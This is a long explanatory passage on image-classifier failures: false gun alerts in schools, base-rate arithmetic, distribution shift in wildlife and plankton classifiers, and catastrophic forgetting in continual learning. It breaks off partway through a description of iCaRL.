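Accounts differ on what the software misread. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he disagreed: "In no sort of way did that look like a gun." The Inspector General's report attributes the alert to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and says the system did not detect the packet itself as a threat. It describes an unidentified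 item extending slightly beyond the fingers, at an angle near the hip or pocket. Allen remembered a different pose, "two hands and one finger out", according to Black Enterprise's *Student Says He Was Handcuffed After Baltimore High School's AI Security System*.

The company's and the Inspector General's explanations both mention how Allen held the object. A network can also classify images without separating the two causes. In photographs of people holding guns, a gripping hand usually appears with the weapon, so a network could learn the hand as a cue. That cue would be a shortcut, because people grip phones and crisp packets too.

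Dietterich and Guyer's blurring experiment suggests a way to find out whether the packet or the hand caused the error. One could blur the packet and leave the hand sharp, then do the reverse, and see which change lowers the software's score for "gun". More pictures of crisp packets in the training data might correct an error caused by shiny foil, but an error caused by the hand would require pictures of many harmless objects in the same grip. Outsiders can't run the test because Omnilert has declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy.

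The Inspector General also found that the software "did not show any bias" against Black students, reasoning that it analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Leaving race out of a program's inputs doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because the images still show skin, and a dark object may be harder to see against a dark hand than against a pale one. To test for this, investigators would have to compare the software's false alarm rates for different groups of students in similar footage.

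### Fewer than 1% and more than 99%

Two similar-sounding figures about the district's alerts measure different things. *The Baltimore Banner* reports the Inspector General's finding that fewer than 1% of alerts required staff to notify the police. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students' lawsuit cites the Inspector General's report for the claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives that did not require a police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* shortens this to 99% false positives.

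Whether an alert needs the police and whether it shows a gun are separate questions, as these invented cases illustrate:

| | Staff call the police | Staff do not call the police |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gun | A student carries a pistol. | A police officer on duty carries a pistol. |
| There is no gun | An object fools the reviewers too. | Reviewers recognise a crisp packet. |

The Inspector General's figure is based on whether the district called the police, while a count of false positives is based on whether the alert showed a real gun. Suppose the district had 3,000 alerts and called the police for 20 of them, or 0.7%, leaving 99% that did not lead to a call. If five of those 20 showed real guns, and 300 of the other alerts showed officers' pistols, then 2,695 alerts, or 90%, would be false.

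False alarms do sometimes bring the police. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that in November 2025 officers searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after an Omnilert warning and found no threat. The students' version may still be close to the truth, because most objects in a school are not guns, but confirming it would require a count of what each alert showed.

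Neither percentage measures the share of ordinary scenes that the software gets wrong. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told *WMAR-2 News* that the county has 12 false positives a day, which across 7,000 cameras would be about one per camera every 19 months. If each camera supplied one image a second for eight hours a day, the software would process about 200 million images daily and get one in 17 million wrong. The frame rate is an assumption and the 12 is a lawyer's claim, but the calculation shows how nearly every alert could be false even if the software almost never misjudges an image.

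### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Suppose one scene in a million contains a gun, and the software detects 99% of guns but raises one false alarm per 10,000 scenes without a gun. In 100 million scenes, it would detect 99 of the 100 guns and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of scenes contain guns, the software catches a share $s$ of them, and it raises an alarm on a share $f$ of the other scenes, then

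$$P(\text{gun} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When guns are this rare, the result depends mostly on $f$:

| Guns caught | False alarms per scene without a gun | Real alerts in 100 million scenes | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
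| 99% | 1 in 1 million | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The detector in the first row would have an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher, yet almost all of its alerts would be false. A low share of real alerts therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is poor, because a good classifier can also produce one where guns are very rare.

A single alert's confidence can mislead for the same reason. According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood alert a confidence of 90%. If engineers train a network on equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, and its probabilities are accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among pictures with guns as among those without. In a school where one scene in a million contains a gun, the chance that a scene with this score shows a gun is about nine in a million. Omnilert's rating may work differently, but without a check against real alerts,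 there is no good basis for reading it as a 90% chance of a gun.

Human review can remove most of the false alarms. If reviewers in the example pass on 95% of the real guns and 2% of the false alarms, the police receive 94 real alerts and 200 false ones. The share of alerts that are real rises from 1% to 32%, but the reviewers reject about five real guns. These figures assume that reviewers are equally good at rejecting every kind of false alarm. They will probably do worse on objects that look like guns, which the software is also most likely to misidentify.

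### A clarinet in Florida and a pistol in Nashville

Human reviewers also failed to stop a false alarm in December 2025 at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Software from ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, classified a student's clarinet as a gun, and the school went into lockdown. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, and that its analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police.

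A clarinet is long, dark and narrow, so it probably shares more features with a rifle than a crisp packet does with a pistol. As at Kenwood, the alert may also have depended on how the student held the object. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests she thought the student had done so.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed another student and himself in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Omnilert's software was running but raised no alert. Futurism quotes the company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, who said the gun was not visible: "This is not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system."

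If that is right, the classifier never received a picture of this gun, so the miss is not evidence that it fails to recognise guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports a later, more specific statement from Omnilert's Blake Mitchell that nobody brandished the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". This does not rule out that a camera without the software recorded the gun. Mitchell added that the company now recommends turning on detection for all eligible cameras.

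The chance of a useful alert depends on whether the gun appears in front of a suitable camera and whether the classifier recognises it. In an invented example where a gun appears in front of a suitable camera in 60% of attacks and the classifier recognises 99% of visible guns, the system detects the gun in about 59% of attacks. A test on pictures of guns measures only the classifier, so it can greatly overstate how much protection a school gets. A survivor of the Antioch shooting has sued Omnilert, alleging that the company knew or should have known about "significant operational limitations" that could cause failures in an emergency.

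These incidents show that each kind of failure can happen, including failures that get past human reviewers. They don't show how often, because newspapers seldom report false alarms that somebody cancels in two minutes, only those that bring armed police, and nobody can count the guns that are never found. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has released little public data on its accuracy or false alarms, and that the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, would not say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat.

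Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapons detection, told *Undark* that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint. He added that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. Three kinds of data would help a district judge a system:

- the number of hours of footage the software searched, and the number of alerts it raised;
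- what each alert showed, including replicas and officers' weapons;
- the share of guns it caught when testers carried them past the school's own cameras.

The staged tests matter most for missed guns, because real attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate.

### The case for reporting too much

Omnilert defends its false alarms as part of the design. After the students sued, the company apologised for what they went through and said that it designed the system to send every possible firearm to trained reviewers, because no outcome is worse than a missed gun. Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent at the time, similarly said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* that the program did what it was supposed to do by alerting people so they could take a look.

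The argument is sound as far as the first reviewer. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a gun and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Sending the alert on is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, and missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad, the reviewer should see any alert with more than a 0.01% chance of being real. Alerts that are real 1% of the time easily qualify. But if a false alarm sends armed officers towards teenagers, it might be a fiftieth as bad as missing a gun. The threshold then rises to about 2%, and the same alerts no longer qualify. People will disagree about these ratios, but the defence depends on false alarms going no further than the reviewers.

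At Kenwood, people acted on an alert that had been canceled, and Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Holding back every alert until the district's staff have checked it would help prevent this, but would also delay warnings about real guns. The Kenwood review took up to two minutes, while the Antioch attacker fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A detector that waits for reviewers can warn people before such an attack only if it sees the gun well before the shooting starts.

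The students are asking the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. Better protocols could keep a cancelled alert from reaching armed officers, but they would not make the software better at telling a crisp packet from a gun.

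## Wildlife and plankton classifiers moved to new places

Ecologists also leave fixed cameras running unattended. Movement or heat triggers these camera traps, and a classifier sorts the pictures by species. Unlike gun-detection companies, ecologists publish large collections of labelled images, which let researchers separate two failures that look the same to a user. A classifier may mislabel a coyote, a species it knows, because the camera is somewhere new (covariate shift), or label a fox as a coyote because foxes aren't on its list (semantic shift). These failures need different remedies.

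### The same animals in front of new cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images of 15 categories of animal from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten locations on even days, and tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on odd days and on pictures from nine other locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests. The table shows the share of wrong labels in each test.

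| Input to the network | Training locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19% | 41% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer in each burst of pictures | 7% | 16% |

Moving to new locations more than doubled the error rate in every row. Cropping the images, which removes most of the background, halved the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably causes part of the problem. But a crop still contains some background, and the lighting, camera and viewing angle also change between locations. At one new location, the network labelled a bobcat as a cat in all three pictures of a burst, with an average confidence of 0.82.

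Finding the animals was easier than naming them. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors that draw a box around each animal. The detectors' mean average precision, a score that falls with missed animals and false boxes, was about 77% at the training locations and 71% at new ones. With the most confident detection from each burst, it was about 85% at both. Many current systems therefore use a general detector to find the animal and a separate classifier to name it. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes finding animals as broadly transferable and naming them as region-specific.

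An unusual background can also make a classifier miss an animal entirely. Beery and colleagues gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another beach photograph, the closest label was "mammal". These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

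### How a network learns to rely on grass

The cows show a shortcut at work. Suppose a network learns to separate cows from seals, using equal numbers of each. In the training images, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the seals lie on a beach. The network can use two cues:

- The background is either grass or beach, and it matches the usual background for the label in 95% of images.
- The animal's shape and coat also point to the right label in 95% of images. In the other 5%, the animal is too dark, distant or hidden, and looks more like the wrong one.

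A network that guesses has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Using only the animal reduces this to 0.20, and so does using only the background, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the animal. If the two cues go wrong independently, using both reduces the loss to 0.08. The best way to combine them is to add their evidence:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{seal})} = \pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\;\pm\;\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

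Each term has a magnitude of 2.94. One is positive if the animal looks like a cow, and the other is positive if the background is grass.

| Photograph | Animal cue | Background cue | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | +2.94 | +2.94 | 0.997 |
| Cow on grass, hard to make out | −2.94 | +2.94 | 0.50 |
| Clear cow on a beach | +2.94 | −2.94 | 0.50 |
| Cow on a beach, hard to make out | −2.94 | −2.94 | 0.003 |

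The network can't reliably identify a cow on a beach, even when the cow is clearly visible. Its probabilities are correct for the training distribution, where most animals on beaches are seals, so this isn't an optimisation failure. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem, because a network that used only the background would label 95% of held-out images correctly while getting every cow on a beach wrong.

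A better animal cue, one that was right 99% of the time, would raise the clear cow on the beach to a probability of 0.84. Changing the backgrounds would help more. If half of the cows and half of the seals were on grass, the background term would be ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, and the original animal cue alone would give 0.95.

Camera traps make such shortcuts especially likely because each camera photographs the same rocks and trees thousands of times and each location has its own mix of species. If one camera records mostly coyotes, a classifier can learn to use the rocks in its images to predict "coyote".

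### Camera-trap models in 2026

Researchers still treat the drop in accuracy at new places as an open problem. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which introduces a model for British mammals, cautions that such models tend to "learn the cameras as much as the animals". But large pretrained models have reduced the drop in some tests.

In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained European model on 42,719 cropped images in 28 British categories. The model's macro-F1 was 0.991 on held-out crops from the same archive, and it correctly labelled 88.8% of 20,212 images from a separate citizen-science project. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second test used whole images and included empty ones. The model reported an animal in 30% of the empty images and correctly labelled about 92% of the images that contained an animal.

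Some of those images came from contributors whose pictures were also in the training archive, so Fergus ran a stricter test on 1,850 images from contributors with no known pictures in that archive. Accuracy was still about 90%. He cites an earlier experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which the accuracy of the best of six older networks fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at new ones. The two experiments used different animals and images, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

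Performance also varies greatly between cameras. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps. The model received a list of the species expected at each site but no further training. Its accuracy, averaged over species and time, exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

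An obvious remedy is to train the model on labelled pictures from the new site. At 20 sites chosen to cover a wide range of accuracy, Jeon and colleagues did this at regular intervals, always using the past pictures to train and the next period's pictures to test:

| Training at the site | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past pictures | 53.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on past pictures | 82.2% |
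| Improved fine-tuning on pictures from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse, partly because the two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures at a typical site, leaving very few examples of the others. The improved version corrects the loss for this imbalance and changes far fewer weights. Both versions used the same past pictures, so the drop to 53.2% came mainly from the training method.

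The remaining gap between 82.2% and 90.4% is at least partly due to changes over time. Vegetation, weather and the mix of species change, so even a fixed camera can record unfamiliar conditions a few months later. The model trained on all periods also had more training pictures, which may explain some of its advantage.

### New species in a familiar bay

To study new species separately, researchers need to keep the place and the camera the same. Plankton, the small organisms that drift in water, suit this well because one instrument photographs many species in the same bay. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, divided 92 categories of images from Daya Bay in China into three groups:

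- The 54 known categories include jellyfish, which can block the cooling system of a nuclear power plant.
- The 26 near categories are mostly other plankton, such as larvae and small crustaceans.
- The 12 far categories are mainly bubbles, particles and body fragments.

They added a very distant group of seven ordinary image collections, including handwritten digits and house numbers. They trained nine network designs on the known categories, reaching accuracies of 90% to 96%, and tested 22 ways of scoring novelty. The table shows four of these scoring methods, with AUROC first and FPR@95 in brackets. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

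| Score | Near plankton | Bubbles and particles | Ordinary image collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.963 (23%) | 0.976 (14%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.934 (45%) | 0.967 (21%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| Energy | 0.947 (24%) | 0.875 (57%) | 0.941 (36%) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.944 (35%) | 0.935 (37%) | 0.876 (47%) |

Near plankton were the hardest to reject with ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, as one would expect, but the easiest with the maximum softmax probability. A new plankton species may resemble several known ones, which would lower the top probability, while a house number may match one category strongly. However, Han and colleagues report each score on the network where it worked best, and they chose that network separately for the near group and the two far ones. For example, the energy results come from a convolutional network for near plankton and a vision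 transformer for the rest. Some of the differences within a row may therefore come from the networks. Choosing the best network after seeing the results also makes every score look better than it would in use.

Even so, the near results are much better than those for the single-domain datasets described earlier. The maximum softmax probability wrongly flagged only 19% of the familiar images when it caught 95% of the near plankton, compared with averages of 70% or more for the scores tested on those datasets. Training on images from one setting evidently doesn't always make new categories undetectable. The plankton labels are detailed, with seven categories of bristle worm, and that detail may help, as it did with Lang and colleagues' birds.

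The categories in the near group also vary a lot in difficulty. Fish larvae look unlike most of the known categories. But the group also includes a type of copepod (a tiny crustacean) without eggs, and the same type with eggs is a known category. A good average for the group can hide poor results on pairs like this.

As with the gun alerts, even ViM's 14% error rate on bubbles and particles can cause trouble when such images are common. Han and colleagues write that noise makes up the vast majority of plankton images. If 900 of every 1,000 images showed bubbles or particles and the other 100 showed known plankton, ViM would accept about 124 noise images and 95 plankton images, so more than half of the accepted images would be noise.

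An earlier test used ordinary photographs of wildlife. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024), in *COOD*, took a classifier for 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates and combined 19 measures of novelty into one score. They set the threshold so that it rejected 1% of the familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly. At that threshold, they caught these shares of the unfamiliar images:

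| Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 29% | 66% |
| Norwegian plants, insects and other non-vertebrates | 58% | 91% |
| ImageNet pictures without organisms | 55% | 95% |

Foreign vertebrates were clearly the hardest for both methods. The combined score did much better, but Hogeweg and colleagues trained it on other images from the same outside collections, so its training included examples of the kinds of novelty in the test. The test had only 230 foreign vertebrates, so their results are uncertain by about six percentage points either way. People presumably took most of those pictures outside Norway, so the backgrounds may have made the animals easier to identify as foreign. The plankton test avoids that problem because the near plankton come from the same bay as the known ones.

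### What more locations and more species can fix

Adding more training images from the same locations does little to improve accuracy at new ones. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of their images from each location, accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Fergus found that training on a tenth of his crops gave similar accuracy on the separately collected images to training on all of them.

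Training on more locations should help, because more varied backgrounds remove the shortcut in the cow example. Beery and colleagues found little change when they increased the number of training locations from two to ten, although they expected the gap to narrow with many more. But adding locations can't teach a classifier to name a species that isn't on its list. If a tenth of the animals at a site belong to unlisted species, a closed-set classifier can label at most 90% of the animals there correctly.

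Adding species to a classifier's list makes it possible to label them correctly, but also to give their labels to other animals by mistake. Fergus's model labelled 407 pictures of roe deer, 7.6% of the total, as fallow deer, a species that was on its list but not in the test images. A version built on a newer pretrained model reduced this error by 69%. The original version also missed all three pictures of muntjac, another small deer on the list, and labelled 91 pictures of other things as muntjac. The three muntjac pictures came from a single burst, so they are very little evidence of how well the model recognises the species.

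Training on more animals also does not guarantee better detection of species outside a classifier's categories. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with three pretrained on animals, testing them on African wildlife. The ImageNet network was more accurate on the known species, and the paper concludes that broader training, including on inanimate objects, is more effective for detecting unknown ones.

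Training that helps a model name known species can make it worse at detecting new ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes tests of image-text models on iWildCam, a series of camera-trap datasets that grew out of Beery's work. Training the models on a few labelled examples made them much better at naming known species. But methods that used no such examples were better at detecting new species, perhaps because the extra training made the models less sensitive to small differences between known and unknown animals.

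Training on more locations or more species does not fully solve the problem when both change at once. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) was the first designed to test this, with a new region and a different list of species. In a new region, a novelty detector may flag a coyote, which it was trained on, because the background is unfamiliar, and accept a fox, which it was not trained on, because it resembles a coyote. A model's confidence is of limited help in judging whether to trust it at a new site. Jeon and colleagues found that average confidence at a camera was only moderately related to accuracy, with many exceptions.

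The safest check is therefore to label a sample of pictures from the new site and count both kinds of error. Fergus had earlier helped evaluate camera-trap platforms on their users' own images, and that evaluation concluded that most users would still need to review the software's labels.

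## An image classifier that learns new classes and loses the old ones

If a wildlife classifier that keeps labelling foxes as coyotes is retrained on pictures of foxes alone to correct the error, it soon stops recognising coyotes. This abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias taught a small network the ten handwritten digits in pairs, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9, without showing it earlier pairs again. At the end, its accuracy on all ten digits was 19.9%, which is what a network would score if it recognised nearly every 8 and 9 and nothing else. When they trained the network on all the digits together, it reached 97.9%.

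Networks trained on photographs can also lose old classes as they learn new ones. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, ten at a time. After the last batch, the network used only the ten labels from that batch, so it mislabelled at least 90% of the test images. When trained on all the classes at once, the same design labelled 68.6% of the images correctly.

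Both experiments are examples of class-incremental learning, in which a network learns classes in batches and has to distinguish between all the classes it has seen so far.

### What one training step does to the old classes

Suppose a shop scale knows apples and pears, and its owner wants to add nectarines. The last layer of the network has a bias for each class, which is a constant added to the class's logit. For each training image, the bias of class $j$ changes by

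$$\Delta b_j = -\eta\,(p_j - y_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to the class, $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The network gives its first nectarine a probability of 0.6 for "apple", 0.3 for "pear" and 0.1 for "nectarine". With a learning rate of 0.5, the apple bias changes by −0.30, the pear bias by −0.15 and the nectarine bias by +0.45. The table shows the effect of repeating this step with the same nectarine and changing only the biases. The last two columns are for an apple that the scale originally labelled "apple" with a probability of 0.90.

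| Steps | Apple bias | Pear bias | Nectarine bias | Nectarine: probability of "nectarine" | Apple: probability of "apple" | Apple: probability of "nectarine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −1.08 | −0.66 | +1.74 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10 | −1.47 | −0.97 | +2.45 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.72 |

From the sixth step on, the scale classifies the apple as a nectarine. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so each nectarine it trains on lowers the apple and pear biases a little more.

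In ordinary training, pictures of apples raise the apple bias and other pictures lower it. These effects balance when the average probability the network gives each class equals that class's share of the training images. If all the images show nectarines, the apple share is zero, so the apple bias keeps falling. The network is adapting correctly to training images without apples, but it will still need to recognize the apples customers buy.

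The weights also change, in proportion to the features. If the nectarine's features are 1.9 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, the first step lowers the apple weights by 0.57 and 0.27. For an apple with features 2 and 1, this lowers the apple logit by 1.41, nearly five times as much as the change in the bias does. For an object with none of these features, the weight changes would not affect the apple logit. Adding a near-OOD class can therefore especially damage the old class it resembles.

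### When the shared features change

Networks forget old classes even when each batch of classes has its own output layer, which stops new classes from competing directly with old ones. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each group. The second round of training didn't change the first output layer, but accuracy on the first group still fell because the training changed features that both layers used. For example, a feature that used to respond to whiskers might come to respond to a ship's rigging, but still raise the old output layer's score for "cat".

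To find out which layers were responsible, they compared each layer's output before and after the second round. Layers near the input had hardly changed, while those near the output had changed a lot. This alone doesn't show that the later layers caused the forgetting, so they also ran two kinds of intervention:

- They froze the earliest layers during the second round. This had little effect on how well the network learned the new classes, so those layers didn't need to change.
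- After the second round, they reset some layers to their old values. Resetting the last layers before the output restored much more accuracy on the old classes than resetting the earliest ones.

The pattern held for three network designs, and a further set of tasks built from CIFAR-100 also showed the later layers changing most.

Ramasesh and colleagues also asked which old classes suffer most. In a simplified model where the features stay fixed and only the last layer learns, the effect of a new image $x'$ on the logits of an old image $x$ depends on how much their features overlap:

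$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

where $g_\mu$ is the value of feature $\mu$. For the apple and the nectarine, the overlap is 2 × 1.9 + 1 × 0.9 = 4.7. Multiplying it by the 0.30 from the training step gives the fall of 1.41 in the apple logit. If the overlap is zero, new training has no effect on the old image. If the new images are the same as the old ones and have the same labels, it does no harm. The model therefore predicts the most forgetting at intermediate levels of similarity.

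Their experiments show why it is hard to judge this similarity by eye. Networks that had first learned two animals and two objects forgot the objects more than the animals after training on two new objects. But networks that had first learned only two objects forgot less after training on new objects than after training on animals. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that training only on objects does not teach a network to represent animals with different features, much as training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not teach the earlier network to separate dogs from cats. When they added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first round of training, networks forgot less in the second round.

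### Addition sums and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. They then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

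In a 1959 experiment, people learned to associate nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually, while a neural network later given a similar task forgot it abruptly.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could recognise items they had studied one after another. The networks quickly forgot items they had learned well. As they learned more, they didn't steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes got worse. Training on new data can therefore harm a network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs as well as its ability to give answers it learned earlier.

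A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have completely forgotten a set of items could relearn it very quickly, although later work found that this isn't always true. The two causes of forgetting might explain the difference. A few pictures of apples could correct the biases, but rebuilding changed features would probably take much more training.

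French attributed most forgetting to overlap between the features for old and new items. Networks with fewer active features per item forget less, but they also generalise less well. If apples and nectarines share a feature, a network can reuse what it learned about apples, but learning nectarines can also alter that knowledge.

### Three versions of the same task

Reports that a method prevents forgetting can be misleading, because some tests give the network much more help than others. van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three scenarios, which they illustrate with the five pairs of digits:

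| Scenario | What the network must answer |
|---|---|
| Task-incremental | It is told which pair the digit comes from, and says which of the two it is. |
| Domain-incremental | It is not told the pair, and says only whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. This amounts to saying whether it is even or odd. |
| Class-incremental | It is not told the pair, and says which of the ten digits it is. |

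They compared several methods in all three scenarios, averaging each result over 20 runs. The table gives the accuracy on all the digits after training on the last pair.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one pair at a time | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| New images with the old network's answers | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
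| Generated images of old digits, with the old network's probabilities | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| iCaRL, with 2,000 stored images | not applicable | not applicable | 94.6% |
| All digits together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The difference in chance scores, 50% in the first two scenarios and 10% in the third, doesn't explain why elastic weight consolidation does so well in one column and fails in another. In the class-incremental scenario, the network must also compare digits from different pairs. While it learns the 7s, the loss penalises it for calling a 7 a 1 but never for calling a 1 a 7, because there are no 1s in the training data.

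The task-incremental scenario is rarely realistic for a classifier. A camera-trap user would have to know that an animal belonged to, for example, the batch of species added in March before the software could identify it. A method that scores 99% on this test may therefore be useless to someone who wants to add foxes to an existing list of species.

van de Ven and Tolias limited their scenarios to training with clear boundaries between batches. A later review, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), explains that the scenarios also apply when the data change without clear boundaries.

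### Tying down the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to preserve old abilities without keeping any old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network has many settings of its weights that would work equally well for a new task, so one of them may lie close to the settings that worked for the old task. To find it, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

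$$\text{loss}(w) = \text{loss}_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $\text{loss}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $w_i$ is a weight, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value at the end of the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how important the weight is for the old task. It is the average squared slope of the log probability with respect to that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

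Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and that two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0125. Training will therefore mostly change the second weight.

They tested EWC on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. A network trained the ordinary way forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and still did well on the old ones. They also trained game-playing networks on sets of ten Atari games, with a score of 10 meaning that the network played every game at least as well as a person. The ordinary network stayed below 1, while the network with EWC learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues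 (2025) confirmed the basic result on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper of the same title, and found that EWC made learning new tasks slightly harder.

All of these digit tests kept the labels 0 to 9 and changed only the images, so none of them added a class. When van de Ven and Tolias had the network learn new digits in the class-incremental scenario, EWC did no better than ordinary training.

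The shop scale example suggests a reason. The network had no nectarine output while it was learning apples and pears, so the nectarine bias had no importance for the old task, and EWC leaves it free to rise. Even if the penalty kept the apple and pear biases fixed, the scale would still label the apple in the table a nectarine, starting at the tenth step instead of the sixth.

EWC can help a little even when the network must identify the task. In a test where networks had to name both the digit and which of ten ways its pixels had been shuffled, EWC scored 25%, compared with 17% for ordinary training. Methods that replayed generated or stored images scored between 92% and 96%.

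Even in the task-incremental scenario, earlier studies disagreed about how well EWC works. Van de Ven and Tolias got good results by using values of $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Telling two digits apart is easy, so by the end of training the gradients are tiny, and so are the importances calculated from them. A poor result may therefore mean only that $\lambda$ was too small.

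### Keeping some of the old images

Replay mixes examples of the old classes into the new training data. The loss then pushes the biases for the old classes back up and penalises feature changes that would make the network misclassify those classes. The examples can be stored images or images generated by a model. Generated images worked well for digits, but van de Ven and Tolias caution that digits are easy to generate.

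iCaRL, the method that Rebuffi and colleagues proposed, stores real images within a fixed budget. For CIFAR-100, the budget was 2,000 images, or 200 per class after ten classes and 20 per class after a hundred. For each new batch, iCaRL works in three steps:

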